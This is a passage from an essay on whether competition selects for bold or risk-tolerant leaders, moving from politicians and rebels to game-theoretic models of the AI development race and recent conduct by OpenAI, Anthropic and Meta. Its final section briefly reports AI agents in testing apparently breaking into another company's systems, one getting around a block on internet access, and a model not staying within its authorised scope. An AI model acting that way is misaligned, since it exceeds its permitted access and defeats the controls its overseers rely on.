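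The German survey allows a rough test of whether rising in politics selects for boldness. A seat in the federal parliament is usually a bigger prize than one in a state parliament, so if each step up selected bolder people, federal members should be bolder than state members. They were slightly bolder in most areas, but the differences were not statistically significant.

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found a similar result outside Germany. It gave hypothetical choices to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who were more willing to take risks than the citizens they represent. Neither this study nor the German one included the candidates these politicians had beaten or measured overconfidence.

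A study of ability shows that a better design is possible. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used tests that Swedish men took for military service at about 18, long before any of them held office, so winning office cannot have caused their scores. Those who became politicians had scored higher than average on intelligence and leadership. Measuring risk appetite at the same age would show whether politicians were bold before they entered politics, and comparing them with losing candidates would show whether elections had favoured the bold.

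### Leaders who took power by force

Researchers have even less evidence about the character of military victors. In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict how well they would do compared with the other players, then had them play a wargame as the leaders of two countries in a dispute over diamonds. On average they overrated themselves, and the more confident players were more likely to launch an unprovoked attack. But the players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

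The opposite happened in the simulated wars, where overconfident states took over, partly because a few of them built on a run of lucky conquests. Each player in the experiment faced a single opponent, so nobody could build up a lead this way. The experiment suggests that overconfident people start more fights, but it gives no reason to think they win them.

Revolutions may select for boldness at the start, since a cautious person rarely joins an uprising that will probably end in prison or death. Colgan (2013) argues in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* that revolutions bring to power people with a high tolerance for risk and a strong wish to change the existing order. He found that states led by revolutionaries were more likely to start international conflicts, and that this was true beyond the first few years, when a new regime is least secure.

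Horowitz and Stam (2014) collected the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held power between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) develop this approach in the book *Why Leaders Fight*.

A leader's past as a rebel comes before his time in office, so holding office cannot have caused it, which is an advantage over questionnaires. But it doesn't directly measure risk appetite, and former rebels may start wars for other reasons. They may have learned from their own victory that force works, or have removed the ministers and generals who could have restrained them. Their neighbours may also be hostile because they fear the revolution will spread. If winning made a leader expect to win again, his later aggression doesn't show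 that he was unusually bold or overconfident when he first took up arms.

These records include only people who reached power, which leaves out most of those who tried. Suppose that 100 rebel leaders all score 8 on a scale of willingness to take risks, and that other heads of state average 5. If ten of the rebels win, they will score three points higher than other heads of state, but no higher than the 90 rebels who lost. The winners in this example are bolder than other heads of state because bolder people chose to rebel, and strength or luck then determined which rebels won.

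To find out whether bold commanders are more likely to win, researchers would have to compare victors with the commanders they defeated, and with rebels who failed against similar opponents. They would need evidence from before the outcome, such as letters, orders and forecasts of how long the war would last. Memoirs are a poor substitute because victors write them knowing they won. The shop managers misremembered their own rankings after two months, even when paid to be accurate.

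## Does the race to build advanced AI select risk-tolerant developers?

The race to build advanced AI has no winner yet, so researchers can observe the contestants before success changes them. But they can't yet see what kind of contestant wins, so most of the work on this question is theoretical. In most of the models, competition makes every developer less careful. Whether the least careful developer is also the most likely to win depends on how the developers differ and on whose system does the harm.

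### Why the prize might be a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why some people expect the winner to dominate everyone else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Such systems could help design better ones, which could design better ones still, until they far surpassed humans. A small lead could then grow very quickly. If AI made research ten times faster, a developer that had such AI three months before its rival would make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, in those three months. A state with that lead might locate an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, or build a defence that made the enemy's nuclear weapons useless.

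Some American officials already describe the race as winner-take-all. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race. Still, a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could also start the race, because contestants act on what they believe the prize to be.

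The AI race is also unusual because everyone could share the loss. The losers of a patent race lose only what they spent, but if the winner of the AI race lost control of its system, its rivals and the public could lose everything. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, compares this to the Manhattan Project, some of whose physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, setting the limit for everyone on Earth, including the people he was racing against.

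### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a known maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI succeeds 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

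In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. If each team knows only its own, it chooses

safety = capability ÷ (enmity × number of rivals + 1)

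up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is half of a team's capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.6 chooses 0.3. The first wins by 0.4 to 0.3, so the winner is both more capable and more careful.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.2. That gives it a score of 0.6, which the laggard can match only by taking no precautions. The more careful team wins again, though it is much less careful than before.

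The table gives the chance of a disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and knowledge of capabilities all make the race more dangerous, but the most capable team wins in all three cases. Racing makes every team less cautious, but when two teams with an enmity of 1 know only their own capabilities, the winner is more careful than the loser, with an average safety level of 0.33 compared with 0.17.

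### When teams differ in attitude or belief

The teams differ only in capability. They all have the same level of enmity towards each other and know how dangerous their choices are, so the race can't favour a risk-taker or a team that misjudges the danger.

Enmity also has the same effect as risk appetite in this model. A team with an enmity of 0.6 values a rival's safe success at 0.4, so it would be indifferent between that and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of its own success and a 60 percent chance of disaster. A team that accepts such a gamble because it dreads its rival would make the same choices in the race as one that accepts it because it likes risk.

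Suppose two teams don't know their own capabilities or each other's, but each knows the other's attitudes and beliefs. Letting them differ and solving the model again gives these results:

| Team A | Team B | A's safety | B's safety | A wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.6 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.6 | 63% | 71% | 58% | 34% |
| Enmity 1 | Enmity 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
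| Enmity 1, thinks disasters are half as likely as they are | Enmity 1 | 6% | 35% | 75% | 87% |

In the second row, the team with more enmity or more risk appetite is somewhat more likely to win. The effect is much stronger in the last row, where Team A thinks caution adds little safety, so it takes almost no precautions and wins three times in four. Team B knows the true danger, but it cuts its safety from 50 to 35 percent to stay in the race.

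This effect weakens as capability matters more. If the maximum capability were 2 instead of 1, two teams that judged the danger accurately would both choose full safety. A team that underestimated the danger by half would win 64 percent of the time instead of 75, and the chance of a disaster would be 36 percent. So this kind of race can select for teams that misjudge the danger, most strongly when cutting corners matters more than skill.

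### Luck, and danger from the losers

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model for two states. Luck matters less when a parameter they call decisiveness is higher. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 99 percent when it is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners affects the result more. For the same reason, it should also make the race select more strongly for risk tolerance.

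States that know only their own capability still choose more safety the more capable they are. Telling each state the other's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness is low, because a state that is far behind gives up. It makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because two states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1950s missile race as an example. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

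In one extension, states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it may be worse for democracies than for autocracies, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. Here, incentives make the careful state less careful. But two states with different attitudes to disaster could also have different chances of winning, as in the second row of the table above.

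Polborn removes this kind of selection with one change. In his model, any contestant can cause the catastrophe, not just the winner, and the probability of catastrophe depends on the contestant with the loosest restrictions. Loosening restrictions makes a contestant's technology more powerful and improves its chance of winning.

Suppose one firm would take large risks to win and four others would take only small ones. If the four held back, they would be less likely to win, but the danger would be just as great because the most reckless firm determines it, so each does better by matching that firm. Polborn proves that all firms choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where they don't randomise, and that only the most reckless firm's preferences determine how strict those restrictions can be. Each of the five firms then has a 20 percent chance of winning. The reckless firm therefore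 has a large incentive effect, because it leads the others to take large risks, but there is no selection effect.

The danger can be great even if nobody cares much about winning. Suppose the more reckless of two firms values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe rises steadily as restrictions loosen. In the safest equilibrium, that chance is 7 percent when strength matters moderately (a power of 3 in Tullock's formula) and 42 percent when it matters much more (a power of 30).

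Polborn's result assumes that firms can loosen restrictions at no cost. If the dangerous activity is an expensive investment, firms that care much less about winning may invest less, and the keener firms would then win more often. His models and those of Armstrong and colleagues disagree about selection mainly because they make different assumptions about whose systems are dangerous. If only the winner's system can do serious harm, a careful team has a reason to stay careful while a careless one pulls ahead, but that reason disappears if any team's system can do such harm, because the careful team's restraint then protects nobody.

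The models also differ on how the number of contestants affects the danger. In Polborn's model, the danger is greatest with two firms, because with more rivals a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. With five firms and the power of 3, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 7 percent to a little under 5 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds instead that splitting an industry into more firms raises the danger. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed.

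They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose that whoever builds AGI causes a catastrophe one time in ten, which costs every firm 100, and that otherwise the builder gains 5. The builder then expects to lose 5.5, while a firm whose rival builds AGI expects to lose 10. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, but would rather build it than have a rival do so. Tan's *The Suicide Region* also uses the fear of being beaten to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging the risk of a global catastrophe. These models don't require firms to like risk, so an observer can learn little about a firm's character from seeing it race.

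### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online to act as companies in a technological race, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In every round, each player chose to develop the technology safely and move one step forward, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

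Unsafe moves also paid more in each round:

| Points for the round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing unsafe risked a setback, in which a winner or tied player lost everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. Someone who played unsafe in three of nine rounds, with a maximum of 90 percent, had a 30 percent risk.

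Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction, people who chose riskier gambles did not play differently in the race. The estimated effect was close to zero, and if anything, they played unsafe slightly less often.

The maximum risk also made less difference than the researchers had expected. From the second round onward, participants played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, which did not differ significantly. They added the 10 percent group later.

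The rival's previous move mattered more. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. But in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. They found the patterns in the race by exploring the data after their original predictions failed, and they warn that these patterns don't establish cause and effect.

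The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had played safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to play unsafe. But if the player's own last move had been unsafe, the combined estimates imply that being ahead made the player slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

The rules guarantee that winners play unsafe more often than losers. Both players make the same number of moves, and each unsafe move adds an extra half step, so whoever makes more of them wins. The contest therefore selected unsafe behaviour, but there was no sign that it selected risk appetite, because participants' choices in the gambles did not predict who played unsafe. Some other lasting trait may be involved, since participants who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

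An unsafe move could also reflect good judgment. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That strategy is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize, and 12 for playing unsafe in all nine rounds. A cautious player with accurate beliefs would therefore want to be only slightly less safe than her rival.

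Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas the real race is unusual because the winner's carelessness could also harm the losers. The £2 prize was also far from a decisive advantage, and real developers, unlike the participants, answer to boards, staff and governments.

### How the leading developers have behaved

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has slowed its work several times over safety. In July 2026, it found that AI agents it was testing had probably broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters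 then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks on the company's own risk scale. It still began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

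In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race in which all capabilities are known, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic may have made this change without becoming more tolerant of risk. The new policy also does not rule out pauses. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

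In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps need rivals to agree. In Polborn's model, a careful firm would behave this way, keeping up with its rivals while asking for a rule to slow everyone down. A risk-tolerant firm that wanted to look responsible might do the same.

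Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has taken a different position. Rendall and colleagues quote him in August 2026 on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited the delay as an example of Meta's caution. He may like risk more than Amodei does, but he may also think the danger is smaller, or trust companies more to restrain themselves.

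### What a handful of companies can show

Even if all three companies were plainly reckless, this would be weak evidence of selection. If half of all potential developers were risk-takers and the race favoured nobody, the three leaders would still all be risk-takers one time in eight. The companies' behaviour also changed within months while their chief executives stayed the same, which is easier to explain by incidents and competition than by lasting traits.

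Selection might have happened earlier, when people decided whether to join the race. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe may refuse to build it, which leaves the work to people who are less worried, as in the unilateralist's curse. Others may join because they are worried, believing they will be more careful than whoever would take their place. If they overestimate how careful they are compared with their rivals, this overplacement can add contestants to the race even if no one likes risk.

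A survey could compare the risk estimates of people inside and outside the companies, but a difference would be hard to interpret without knowing the true risk. Suppose that among equally qualified researchers, a third put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent, a third at 15 percent and a third at 40 percent, and that everyone in the last group refuses to work on advanced AI. The average estimate is 20 percent among all the researchers and 10 percent among those willing to do the work. If the true chance is 10 percent, the developers are right on average and those who refused are too pessimistic, but if it is 40 percent, the developers have underestimated it.

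Outsiders' opinions alone are even weaker evidence. Polborn cites a 2023 survey at a Yale meeting in which 42 percent of the invited chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most chief executives don't build AI, and the question did not cover how likely they thought this was or whether they would build AI anyway.
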